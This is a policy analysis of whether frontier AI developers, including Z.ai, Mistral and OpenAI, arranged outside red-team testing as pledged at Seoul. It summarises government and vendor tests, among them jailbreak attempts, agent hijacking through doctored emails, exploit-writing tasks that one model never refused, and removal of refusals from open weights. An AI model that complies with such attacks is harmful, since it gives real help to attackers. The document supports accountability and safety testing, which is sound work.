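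GPT-5.5 counts as "arranged and evidenced" and easily satisfies the middle reading. It satisfies the strong reading only if "release" means public release, and the evidence on its final safeguards is incomplete. The Future of Life Institute also found no mention, at OpenAI or any of the other eight companies, of an independent review of the company's own dangerous-capability evaluations of its current flagship.

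### American practice in 2026

Other American companies did or disclosed less. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute recorded about the flagship models it graded in summer 2026.

| Model | Named outside testers | Highest access reported | Finished before broad internal use | Who published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo, CAISI, British institute | Helpful-only model, up to three weeks | No | OpenAI; testers after review |
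| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | British institute | Unreleased checkpoints, some with the model's reasoning visible | Not stated | Anthropic; testers after review |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters off, up to three weeks | Not stated | Google DeepMind |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Eight, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio | Helpful-only model | Yes | Meta |
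| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | None | Not stated | Not stated | None |

The first four companies each named at least one tester, gave it access to the model before public release, had it examine at least one severe risk, and published a summary. These practices are a reasonable yardstick for the seven signatories outside the United States. A three-week test would be unusually long even by American standards, and no company in the table reported giving outsiders its weights before release.

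Later releases give little reason to raise the standard. OpenAI's card for the next model, GPT-5.6, again included work by the British institute and Apollo. For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power and called for legal mandates.

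A company outside the United States may have fewer testers to turn to, but this only partly excuses a lack of external testing. Any company can try to hire a private evaluator, and several have home governments with relevant expertise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together governments to develop methods for testing AI, includes Canada, France and South Korea, the home countries of Cohere, Mistral, Naver and Samsung. China and the United Arab Emirates are not members, so Zhipu, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute lack that route.

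### Hard cases

Suppose an AI safety institute downloads a model whose developer has published the weights, and tests whether it helps with hacking. The verdict is "tested by outsiders without the company's arrangement", because the developer did nothing to bring the test about. This holds however good the work is, and even if the tester is a government. The verdict would change if the developer had supplied an early copy or agreed to the test in some other way, but not if it had only replied to the published results.

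A regulator's filing requirement is harder to classify, because the company does cooperate. Often the company files only its own answers and test results, so no outsider has tested the model. If the regulator or a laboratory working for it runs the model and checks for severe risks, the company has agreed to an external evaluation, even if the law left it no choice. The Seoul text does not require evaluations to be voluntary. Counting a filing requires evidence that the regulator or its laboratory ran such tests, and an approval number is not enough.

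American state laws illustrate the difference between filing a report and testing a model. The Future of Life Institute quotes rules from California, New York and Illinois that require large developers, when they release a frontier model, to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could presumably comply by reporting that none were. Illinois will also require an annual outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the developer follows its own framework and need not test the model.

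Experts who comment on a safety framework without using the model have not evaluated the model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked such advisers where the model's safeguards against hacking might obstruct legitimate security work. A company can cite such advice when it explains the role of outsiders under commitment VIII, but the advice does not count as red-teaming.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, is a more borderline case. OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as its staff could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Outside assessors then spent several weeks studying the method and the records of the model's answers, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations. On its own, this review does not support the verdict "arranged and evidenced", because the outsiders assessed the company's test and did not run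 their own. It probably still revealed more than a few days of typing questions into a chatbot would, and OpenAI fairly argued that few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI also invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. That counts as an external evaluation, although OpenAI does not call it red-teaming, because outsiders used the models and tried to get dangerous help from them.

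Security vendors sometimes test a well-known model without being asked and publish alarming results. These tests fall under "without the company's arrangement" if they cover severe risks. A vendor that sells protection against the flaws it reports has a commercial reason to find many, so its method deserves more attention than its headline figure. Universities have no such product to sell, but their tests can also go wrong when nobody at the developer checks the results. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, as the Future of Life Institute reproduced it, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a zero on its test of social bias, which accepts only answers that match the expected text. A capable model should get some right by luck, so the zero seems more likely to come from a mismatch in answer format. The overall score of 0.87 matches the average of the other four tests.

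A company that runs a public benchmark itself has not arranged an external evaluation, even though outsiders wrote the questions. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran CVE-Bench, a set of 40 exercises in attacking web applications, but used only 34 because of technical trouble. It disclosed this, and nothing suggests that it dropped the hard ones, but outsiders reading the score still depend on the company for the choice of exercises, the settings and the count. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, criticised the fact that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. With a public benchmark, the company no longer writes the test but may still grade itself. The test is external if the benchmark's makers run it on a model that the company has given them.

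### Why open weights do not settle the matter

Several of the seven companies, including the Technology Innovation Institute, publish model weights, which makes outside testing much easier after release. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without a contract, a usage cap or a confidentiality agreement, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. This is the highest level of access in the Future of Life Institute's survey, and more than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reported giving their chosen testers. A developer can therefore argue that publishing the weights is the most generous form of external evaluation.

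The argument fails for two reasons. Outsiders can test an open model, but nobody has to, and an obscure one may never attract a biologist or hacker with the time to examine it. More importantly, the results come too late. After the British institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI could change them because the model ran on its own servers. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one. That is why OpenAI had to estimate the worst case for gpt-oss before releasing it.

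A better defence is that a new open model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already available for download. That may well be true of a model less capable than its competitors, and it would justify a shorter test. The developer still needs evidence that its model is no more dangerous than the others, and an outsider could check the comparison before release at modest cost. If a model had no outside test before release and the developer arranged none afterwards, it is therefore at best "tested by outsiders without the company's arrangement", however many people have downloaded it.

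## Zhipu and the other Chinese signatories

There is far more evidence about Zhipu than about the other two Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019. It now calls itself Z.ai, and its main products are the GLM language models. It went public on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

Z.ai also answered three successive rounds of the Future of Life Institute's company survey, published in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Its answers on outside testing contradict one another, but it was the only Chinese company to reply in the last round. Four of the nine companies did not reply, including Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

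### Three answers in a year

In each round the institute asked whether the company had commissioned independent organisations to test its best public model before release. The tests had to cover the dangerous capabilities the company had prioritised, and the testers could have no financial or governance ties to it. Z.ai answered yes in the first two rounds and no in the third.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025), Z.ai ticked the box for commissioned testing but then wrote: "We intend to share our model with certain independent organizations". It preferred not to name them. In its follow-up answers, it described the testers' access in some detail (filters off, more than three weeks, no cap on queries), but on record-keeping it said only that it would ask the evaluators whether it could retain their exchanges with the model. It also ticked four arrangements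 for publishing the results, ranging from complete freedom for the testers to a report issued by the company after possible redactions. The four could reflect different terms for different testers, but it seems more likely that Z.ai was describing the terms it would offer for tests that nobody had yet run.

By December 2025 Z.ai's answer was more specific. It named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) as the tester of GLM-4.6 and gave the subject as "General Safety Issues". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the reply, CAICT received a helpful-only model with unlimited queries, Z.ai kept no logs, and CAICT could publish after release without permission. The longest access was apparently more than three weeks again. On paper these were better terms than OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in the same round, where queries were capped and testers needed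 approval to publish their pre-release results. The institute's only source for Z.ai's terms was the company's own survey response.

In July 2026, Z.ai ticked a box on a form to report that it commissioned no external testing before release. It added no comment, and the form did not require it to answer the remaining questions on the subject.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
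| Outside tests commissioned before release? | Yes, but described as an intention | Yes | No |
| Tester | Undisclosed | CAICT | None |
| Subject | Not stated | "General safety issues" | None |
| Highest access | Filters off | Helpful-only model | None |
| Testers' right to publish | Four arrangements ticked | After release, without approval | None |

### A change of practice or of question

The Future of Life Institute revised this part of the survey for 2026. It wanted to record every external evaluation and judge the evaluators' independence separately, so it added a question about each tester's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company. The main question kept its old wording, including the condition that testers have no such ties, and a company that answered no to it did not have to answer the new question. The revision therefore gave Z.ai no direct reason to change its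 answer from yes to no.

It may have had an indirect effect. Someone at Z.ai may have read ahead, seen that naming CAICT would now require describing the company's relationship with a state body, and decided that CAICT did not meet the condition. This is speculation, because Z.ai gave no explanation.

Which model Z.ai answered for may matter more. The 2026 form still listed GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's frontier model, although the institute graded GLM-5. If Z.ai answered for GLM-4.6, it was withdrawing its earlier claim about that model. But the form was equally out of date for other companies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered for their current models, so Z.ai probably did too. Its two answers would then be compatible: CAICT looked at GLM-4.6, and no outsider commissioned by Z.ai looked at GLM-5 before release.

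Alternatively, Z.ai may have done much the same thing both times and described it more strictly in 2026. The institute had asked about dangerous capabilities, and "general safety issues" never matched that well. Z.ai had already shown in July 2025 that it would answer yes based on an intention. Its no is also the least flattering of the three answers, which makes it the easiest to believe. Z.ai probably never had much of a severe-risk testing programme, and this evidence gives little reason to think it abandoned one.

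Other answers also changed or conflicted with the public record. In July 2025 Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) under control, but by December it apparently said it was still working on one. In December it also appears to have told the Future of Life Institute that its safety framework was published and partly in force. METR lists Zhipu among the signatories without a framework, and the institute found none in 2026 either. A company's positive answer in this survey is weak evidence unless outside evidence supports it.

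### Whether CAICT counts

CAICT is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Under the Seoul text, home governments and the bodies they choose count as external testers, so CAICT is as eligible to test a Chinese model as the British institute is to test one from Google DeepMind in London.

China also has no obvious alternative within government. Its counterpart to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. A Chinese signatory that wants its models tested through its home government has to go to a body like CAICT.

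CAICT's independence is harder to judge. It has no reported stake in Z.ai, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites a legal study that describes the Chinese state as at once regulator, investor, supplier and customer of the country's AI companies. As a ministry's institute, CAICT may find it awkward to publish bad news about a company that the government wants to succeed. The same worry applies, less strongly, to any government testing its own national champion, and the signatories accepted it when they put home governments on the list. This worry is a reason to publish the results, but not to disqualify the tester.

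The main difficulty is that it is unclear what was tested. "General safety issues" could cover anything from insults to nerve agents, and in Chinese regulation "safety" often means the political and social acceptability of a model's answers. Z.ai did tick an option stating that all external evaluations on situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence were complete before broad use inside the company. However, the institute had written that option, and according to the *Indicator Survey Responses*, Z.ai had ticked the same one in July, when its tests were only planned.

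CAICT can test for severe risks. In November 2025 it published an evaluation of fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. Zhang and colleagues report that the evaluation was partly concerned with how often people without professional skills succeeded in generating complete attack code, which is the kind of question the Seoul signatories had in mind. But an evaluation covering three developers at once looks more like a study of models already on the market than a test that Z.ai requested before a launch. If Z.ai did submit GLM-4.6 for it, the company could improve its standing by saying so.

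GLM-4.6 therefore barely qualifies for the verdict "arranged on the company's word only". Z.ai named its tester, which xAI did not do for Grok 4, and answered the same question about dangerous capabilities, so judging it more harshly than xAI would be inconsistent. But neither Z.ai nor CAICT has shown that the testing covered a severe risk. If CAICT confirmed that it tested GLM-4.6 for a named danger, the model would move up to "arranged and evidenced". The current evidence does not establish that Z.ai met the middle reading of the pledge, let alone the strong one.

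### Filing and security assessment

A Chinese company needs official clearance before it opens a chatbot to the public. Under the internet regulator's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which date from August 2023, the developer must register any model that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and must pass a security assessment before release. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China. Breaches of China's national rules on AI and data can lead to fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service or, in serious cases, prison. American companies in 2024 faced no comparable penalties for skipping tests they had promised the White House.

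The best argument in favour of the Chinese signatories is that a compulsory review by a regulator who can stop a launch is worth more than a voluntary test by a friendly contractor. The Future of Life Institute takes this argument seriously enough to brief its graders on Chinese law, and it suggests that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with the state through other channels. It leaves open whether a company is more likely to follow its own pledge, as in America, or a draft standard that is not yet in force, as in China.

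The argument is right about enforcement, but the assessment covers different risks. To pass, a provider has to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into test criteria covering 31 categories of risk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mostly address content and security harms rather than catastrophes. According to the institute's own summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly deals with frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. A GLM model could pass every stage without anyone checking whether it would help a novice culture a pathogen.

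It's also doubtful how much of the testing is external. Providers do much of the work themselves, using the method in a formally voluntary standard to meet their filing duties, and a filing alone does not show that officials ran the model. Open-weight models leave another gap, because the measures concern services offered to the public and Chinese AI rules often exempt open-source models. A developer can obtain clearance for its own chatbot while other people download the same model and run it without the chatbot's filters.

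Chinese authorities know about the gap. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document of September 2025, warns of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommends regular safety testing. A draft standard in Shanghai lists malicious software, weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but its section on what developers must evaluate covers only cyberattacks. Once a binding version exists, a Chinese filing could become good evidence of severe-risk testing, but as of 2026 it is not. A Shenzhen regulation of 2022 requires risk assessment in advance for high-risk applications, but it does not specify the risks or apply to Z.ai, which is based in Beijing.

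### The Chinese industry's own commitments

In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. Zhang and colleagues name Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance among them but do not say whether Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI signed. The signatories promised to assess the safety of their models before public release and to keep testing them throughout their life, "including security assessments, red teaming, and alignment checks".

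METR links to an article on how closely the domestic pledge mirrors the Seoul commitments. The pledge is weaker than those commitments on outside testing, because the quoted passage mentions red-teaming without saying who should do it, so a company could use its own staff. The pledge is therefore little evidence that Chinese signatories have accepted outside testing, though it shows that red-teaming was a familiar idea in the Chinese industry by the end of 2024.

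A revised version appeared in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and five more companies joined. The companies now pledge to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Zhang and colleagues also report that DeepSeek, which is not a Seoul signatory, has tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not released the results.

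Few companies have visibly acted on the pledge. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published results of risk evaluations. Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, have also written a model safety framework for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt a release, with specific thresholds for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. The laboratory also runs its own frontier risk evaluations, using methods close to those used in Britain and the United States. Z.ai therefore could not easily blame a lack of expertise in China, since it had a template to copy and at least one qualified organisation to ask.

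### Tests that Z.ai did not arrange

The most informative outside test of a GLM model came from the US government. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed three weeks later. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers. For the mathematics questions, it used a prompt by Z.ai from the model's public page. Nothing in the assessment suggests that Z.ai took part.

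CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model available at its release, and probably the best at hacking among open-weight models. In one set of exercises, models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with about 40% each for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Based on several tests combined, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

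GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most requests whose malicious purpose was obvious, even when CAISI used well-known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI set it ten exploit development tasks without the openly criminal framing. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, though much more often than the American ones. None of the publicly known attacks that hijack an AI agent through a doctored email or calendar entry succeeded against it, although CAISI's own automated attacks had more success.

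These results probably understate what a determined user could do, because CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place and anyone with the weights can remove them. The biology test also measured only how willingly and fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct, so the assessment leaves open whether GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and reports on the gap between American and Chinese models, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its report does not seem one-sided. It credits GLM-5.2 with strengths that Z.ai had not advertised, and several of its benchmarks are public, so others can repeat them.

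CAISI says Z.ai itself reported no results for hacking, agent security or safeguards. An outside test before release might have shown that the model did not refuse requests to develop exploits, when Z.ai could still have fixed this in every copy.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also included GLM-5.2 in a comparison of models' hacking abilities. Because of both governments' tests, the model is rated "tested by outsiders without the company's arrangement", but these tests do not count toward Z.ai's own compliance.

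Another outside rating, the *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* from the Zurich group EuroSafeAI, falls short even of that. It gave GLM-5 a C in early 2026, with 63 points out of 100. The model scored 96 for resisting political manipulation and propaganda and zero for resisting historical revisionism. That zero may matter a good deal to people who use the model to learn about the past, but it doesn't affect the verdict because it has no bearing on severe risks.

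### Z.ai's own reasons

Z.ai has said little about why it does not arrange severe-risk tests. The closest it has come to giving a reason is in another part of the *Indicator Survey Responses* of July 2025, where it said it had not published its plan for controlling AGI because its models had not yet reached that level. Applied to testing, this would be a version of the frontier exemption. But the bar in the Seoul text is the best existing models, not AGI, and the company was not answering a question about testing.

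Z.ai would have some support if it claimed the exemption directly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and clearly behind the leading American systems. Z.ai's launch announcement weakens that case by placing the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI disputed the comparison, having measured GLM-5.2 well below even Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark. To claim the exemption, Z.ai would have to accept CAISI's less flattering result. It has not asked for the exemption in its survey answers.

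Another possible explanation is political, though Z.ai has not given it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University centre, Dong argues that Beijing can't separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Washington, in turn, is little reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider has verified. Z.ai itself has had to deny American allegations of military ties. It might therefore hesitate to give an unreleased model to CAISI, or to a contractor whose other clients are OpenAI and Anthropic. But that would explain only a reluctance to use foreign testers, and Z.ai had already named a Chinese one.

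Z.ai's size doesn't explain much about its record on external testing either. In late 2025 it said it had 20 to 30 technical safety staff, which is enough to supply a tester with a model and answer questions. It also appears to have claimed a written policy of telling the regulator if a model crossed its threshold for unacceptable risk. Following that policy would require measuring the risk, but GLM-5's published documentation, as the Future of Life Institute read it, mentions no tests for scheming, manipulation or the ability to automate AI research. The institute's reviewers described Z.ai's habit of deferring to government guidance on the most extreme risks as "complete passivity".

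Z.ai's answer of July 2026, a plain no, is an explanation of sorts under commitment VIII, so on the weak reading Z.ai has done part of what it promised. The answer covers only the testing of models, not reviews of a safety framework, and Z.ai has published no framework for an outsider to review. The companies that ignored the survey have not given even a partial explanation, unless they have done so elsewhere.

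### MiniMax and 01.AI

Much less is on record about the other two Chinese signatories. MiniMax is a Shanghai developer of language, video and speech models. 01.AI is a Beijing start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China. The Future of Life Institute grades neither company, so they have not been asked the questions to which Z.ai gave its three answers.

METR lists MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories without a safety framework, and Zhang and colleagues also reported in June 2026 that none of the three Chinese companies had published one. Neither source records an external evaluation that MiniMax or 01.AI commissioned, or any explanation of the role outsiders play. The verdict for both is "no evidence found", but it has weaker support than the verdict on Z.ai because a list of frameworks would not include a test that a company mentioned only in a model's technical notes.

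More than a year after the Paris summit, 01.AI and MiniMax's late signing no longer explains their missing frameworks. Each also had to arrange external red-teaming if it has had a frontier model since joining. 01.AI could perhaps argue that it has not. For MiniMax, the answer depends on what it claimed for its best model at launch. Having no frontier model would excuse the missing tests but not the missing frameworks.

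The domestic rules apply to both companies as they do to Z.ai, with the same limits. If Shanghai's draft standard comes into force, MiniMax may have to test whether its models help with cyberattacks before Z.ai has to. The draft requires an evaluation committee and a detailed report that includes the rates of false alarms and missed dangers. If outsiders sat on that committee and ran the tests, MiniMax would have undergone an external evaluation.

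## Mistral and Cohere

Mistral, in Paris, is the only one of the seven non-American signatories based in the EU. The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses the severe risks of the most advanced models, which no binding Chinese rule does, yet Mistral has published no safety framework and named no outside tester. Cohere, in Toronto, has a framework that explains what outsiders do, but it concentrates on everyday business risks and sets aside most of the dangers in the Seoul text.

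### What Mistral has published

Mistral released Mistral Large 3 on 2 December 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download and modify it. The company called it "our most capable model to date" in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The Future of Life Institute added Mistral to its index in July 2026, graded this model, and ranked the company last of nine.

The institute found no public mention of external testing before the release. It also found nothing about tests by Mistral's own staff for biological and chemical weapons, hacking or manipulation. The second gap may be more serious, because Commitment I firmly obliges a company to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, and Mistral could have done that without an outside tester.

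Other descriptions of the model provide little of the missing information. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which tracks the openness of AI models, found no paper or preprint on Large 3. It described the model card, the short document that accompanies a release, as mainly information on running the model. That description may be wrong, because the entry links to the card of a MiniMax model instead of Mistral's.

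Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* (July 2026) reports the company's reply to the ranking, which placed it last. Mistral argued that the criteria suit closed models and penalise open-weight ones, because businesses that use an open model decide how to calibrate and deploy it and can build the safety controls they need. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that he had expected more from Mistral and that the institute had contacted the company many times.

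Mistral has a point about parts of the index. One indicator rewards companies for protecting a model's safeguards against retraining, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. But any developer can say whether an outsider tested its model before release, and OpenAI brought in outside reviewers for its open-weight model, gpt-oss. A customer's controls protect only that customer's product, and someone who downloads the model to write malware will not install them. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish open weights, and all three ranked above Mistral in the index.

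In August 2026 Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a small open model that screens text and images for unsafe content. It may help customers who want a filter, but it is a product and provides no information about how dangerous Mistral's main models are.

Mistral also has not published the safety framework that was due by the Paris summit. METR's March 2025 list of twelve developers with published policies did not include it. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Mistral publish a framework, and its reviewers wrote that the company's leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk.

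### How outside testing acquired legal weight in Europe

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. It presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(b), which contains the duty, does not mention outsiders. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, treats independent external testing as an option.

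The firmer rule on outside testing is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to show companies how to comply with the AI Act. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter expected it to cover between five and fifteen companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act.

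Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk. They also promise the evaluators enough time, computing power and engineering support, and information such as the results of earlier tests. Adequate access can include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. No company in the 2026 index reported giving testers access to activations. Companies must not store or analyse what testers type without the testers' permission. OpenAI offers this protection only on request and where technically possible.

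The Code is also clearer about timing than the Seoul text. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company has to submit a report on the model, covering external evaluations, before release. So an outside test that starts after the launch would usually come too late. This requirement is close to the strong reading of the Seoul pledge.

| | Seoul commitments | Safety chapter of the EU Code |
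|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that equal or surpass the most advanced | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Standard for testers | None | Qualified and independent |
| Timing of outside tests | Not stated | Results go into a report due before release |
| Access and resources | Not stated | Adequate access, information, time and support |
| Exceptions | None stated for red-teaming | A similarly safe model, or no evaluator available |
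| Enforcement | None | European Commission, under the AI Act |

The exceptions could matter a good deal to a company like Mistral. According to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company may skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, which it can show partly through comparable benchmark results. A developer that trails the leaders could often make that case. It would be less convincing when an open-weight model is compared with a closed one, because similar benchmark scores do not mean similar safeguards, and users can strip the safeguards from the open model.

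A company may also skip external testing if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Mistral could hardly rely on this exception without approaching the private firms that already test American models. The exception seems more useful to a small developer with a tight schedule, and it could become an excuse if the Commission accepted a superficial search.

The first draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office, the Commission's department for general-purpose AI, among the possible testers, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final Code leaves it to the company to find an evaluator.

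The Code is not legally binding, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board accept it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. A signatory that ignores the rule on evaluators does not automatically break the law, but it loses the simplest way to prove compliance and has to convince the Commission by other means. A company that never signed must still assess and mitigate systemic risk under the Act. Outside testing is therefore now close to a legal duty for the companies in scope, whereas under the Seoul pledges it was voluntary.

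### Whether the rule covers Mistral

Mistral signed the Code in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI*, an entry in Europe Alternatives' directory of European software suppliers. The directory is a weak source for a legal commitment, but the claim is consistent with Mistral's statement to AFP that the company complies with the AI Act.

Signing the Code obliges Mistral to use outside evaluators only if it has a model with systemic risk, and Mistral does not put Large 3 in that class. Its legal page, *Mistral Large 3.0*, classifies the model simply as a "General Purpose AI Model". If that classification is correct, Mistral could comply fully with the Code without showing Large 3 to any outside evaluator.

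The label is plausible. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but activates only 41 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or roughly 250 billion operations per token for this model. Training would reach 10^25 operations after about 41 trillion tokens, more text than most developers have reported using. However, later stages of training add to the total, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing how much data Mistral used.

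The classification also depends initially on Mistral's own judgement. A provider must notify the Commission if its model crosses the threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. Mistral's classification stands until the Commission acts. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that partly follow the providers' own criteria. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as when a company decides to stop testing. This taxonomy would miss models that developers classify as out of scope unless it also covered the classification itself.

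Mistral's statement that it complies may therefore be accurate without showing whether outsiders test its models. The company publishes the summaries of training data that the Act requires. *Ministral 3 3B*, the AI Accountability Lab's assessment of the summary for one of Mistral's small models, gave the summary a C for transparency and a C for usefulness, and noted that it lacked a list of the websites Mistral had crawled. Mistral is evidently making some effort to meet the general duties, but those duties don't require it to let an outsider test Large 3 for severe risks.

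The EU threshold and the Seoul definition can also lead to different results for the same model, because the EU's presumption depends on a fixed amount of computation while the Seoul definition rises with the best models on the market. A developer could train a model past 10^25 operations, trail the leaders by a year, and need outside testing in Europe but not under the Seoul pledge. An unusually efficient developer might match the leaders with less computation. Its model would be a frontier model under the Seoul definition, but the EU would not presume systemic risk unless the Commission designated the model.

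The same question arises with Mistral Large 4. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) covered its launch on 6 October 2026, four months after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. If Large 4 crossed the threshold, Mistral had to give the AI Office a report before release, with either an outside evaluation or a reason for not having one. On 29 October, Euronews published *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). If that model was Large 4, Mistral had about three weeks between launch and the release of the weights in which it could still have changed every copy in response to an outsider's findings.

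### What the Commission can enforce

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena sets out. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The power to run evaluations could matter most for Mistral, because the Commission could test a model that the company had never shown to anyone.

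The first visible tests are of American models. In September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. OpenAI gave access about a week after launching Astra. Anthropic gave access five months after first announcing its model, although it had agreed in principle in June.

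The ENISA tests are weak evidence that the AI Act works, though Clubic treats them as an early application of it. Anthropic agreed before the Commission had any enforcement powers, and the Commission did not say whether political pressure secured the access. Both companies also had a commercial interest in good relations with European governments that were worried about hacking.

The Commission is still working out who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. The AI Office put a proposal for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and published its response on 21 October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It wants evaluators to have expertise in the relevant field and to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer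 criteria on financial independence, which is understandable because developers usually pay their testers. The AI Office says its views may change.

Mistral therefore cannot yet be sure which evaluators the Commission would accept. That might excuse some hesitation over whom to hire, but it does not explain why Mistral named no tester for a model it released in December 2025, because almost any competent outsider would have satisfied the middle reading of the Seoul pledge.

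### Tests of Mistral models by others

Outsiders have tested Mistral's models, apparently on their own initiative. In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI published a red-team report on two Mistral models that handle both images and text. Euronews (2025) reported that the testers had obtained harmful content from the models, and quoted Enkrypt's chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, on the implications for child protection and national security. Mistral commented after publication, but that does not make the work an arranged evaluation. Enkrypt sells protection against the kind of flaws it reported.

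A more favourable result came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. Its *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation* rates a November 2024 version "Very Good" overall, the second highest of five grades, on a French-language safety benchmark. The benchmark includes questions about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, so it touches on a severe risk. But the overall grade also includes answers on defamation, hate and intellectual property, and the test measures how often a system gives an unacceptable answer, not how much it could help a determined attacker.

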